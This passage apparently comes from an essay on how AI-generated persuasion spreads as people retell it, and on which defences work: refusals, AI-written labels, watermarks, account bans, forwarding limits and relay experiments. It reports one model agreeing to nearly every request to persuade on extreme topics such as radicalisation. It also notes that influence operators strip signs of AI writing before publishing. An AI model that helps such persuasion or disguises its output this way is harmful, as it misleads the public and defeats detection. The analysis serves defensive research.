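Any defence that reduces the direct effect reduces the indirect effect in proportion, so it is most reliable to act on the model itself. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. In February 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always declined, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. But refusals can't help much with ordinary politics, because it is legitimate to ask a model to argue for a driving charge, for example.

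Labels that identify messages as AI-generated are weaker. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and others in which 1,601 Americans read a short policy argument. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points. Labelling them as AI-written changed neither that effect nor how likely people were to share them, although 92% of participants believed the label.

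Even a label that worked would protect only people who saw the original or an exact copy. The label disappears as soon as the woman puts the argument in her own words, and people often drop the source of a story when they repeat it. Invisible watermarks have the same weakness. Operators also remove signs of AI writing on purpose. In both "Trolling Stone" and the Russian operation in Africa, someone removed the em dashes from ChatGPT's text before publishing it.

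Banning accounts stops them from posting new messages, but people can keep repeating the earlier ones, and the operators may return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts linked to a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier.

Measures that make people less likely to pass a message on, such as limits on forwarding, are most useful when r is high. Halving r from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the total from 10 times the direct effect to 1.8 times, but halving it from 0.15 barely changes the total. These measures would also suppress accurate messages unless they applied only to suspicious ones.

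Another option is to help people pass on how reliable a claim is. A writing assistant could show a reminder like the one that worked in Graeber and colleagues' experiments, but it couldn't do this when people talk in person. The mayor can do better by asking advisers to record where each argument came from, checking the original evidence, and consulting someone who hasn't used the same chatbot.

Developers could also run a shorter version of the missing experiment by adding a human relay to their tests. Each participant would explain the issue to a second person, and the researchers would measure that person's attitudes. One relay would be enough for most purposes, because the first round accounts for most of the indirect effect unless r is above 0.5.

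This would measure s but not q. To measure q, researchers would have to let participants go home and talk freely. That creates an ethical problem if the messages are manipulative, because participants might mislead friends who never agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues made participants watch a video and pass a quiz about the study before they left, so that nobody went away misled, but participants would then have little reason to repeat the argument sincerely. Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring q with accurate arguments on ordinary issues and studying manipulative ones only in the laboratory.
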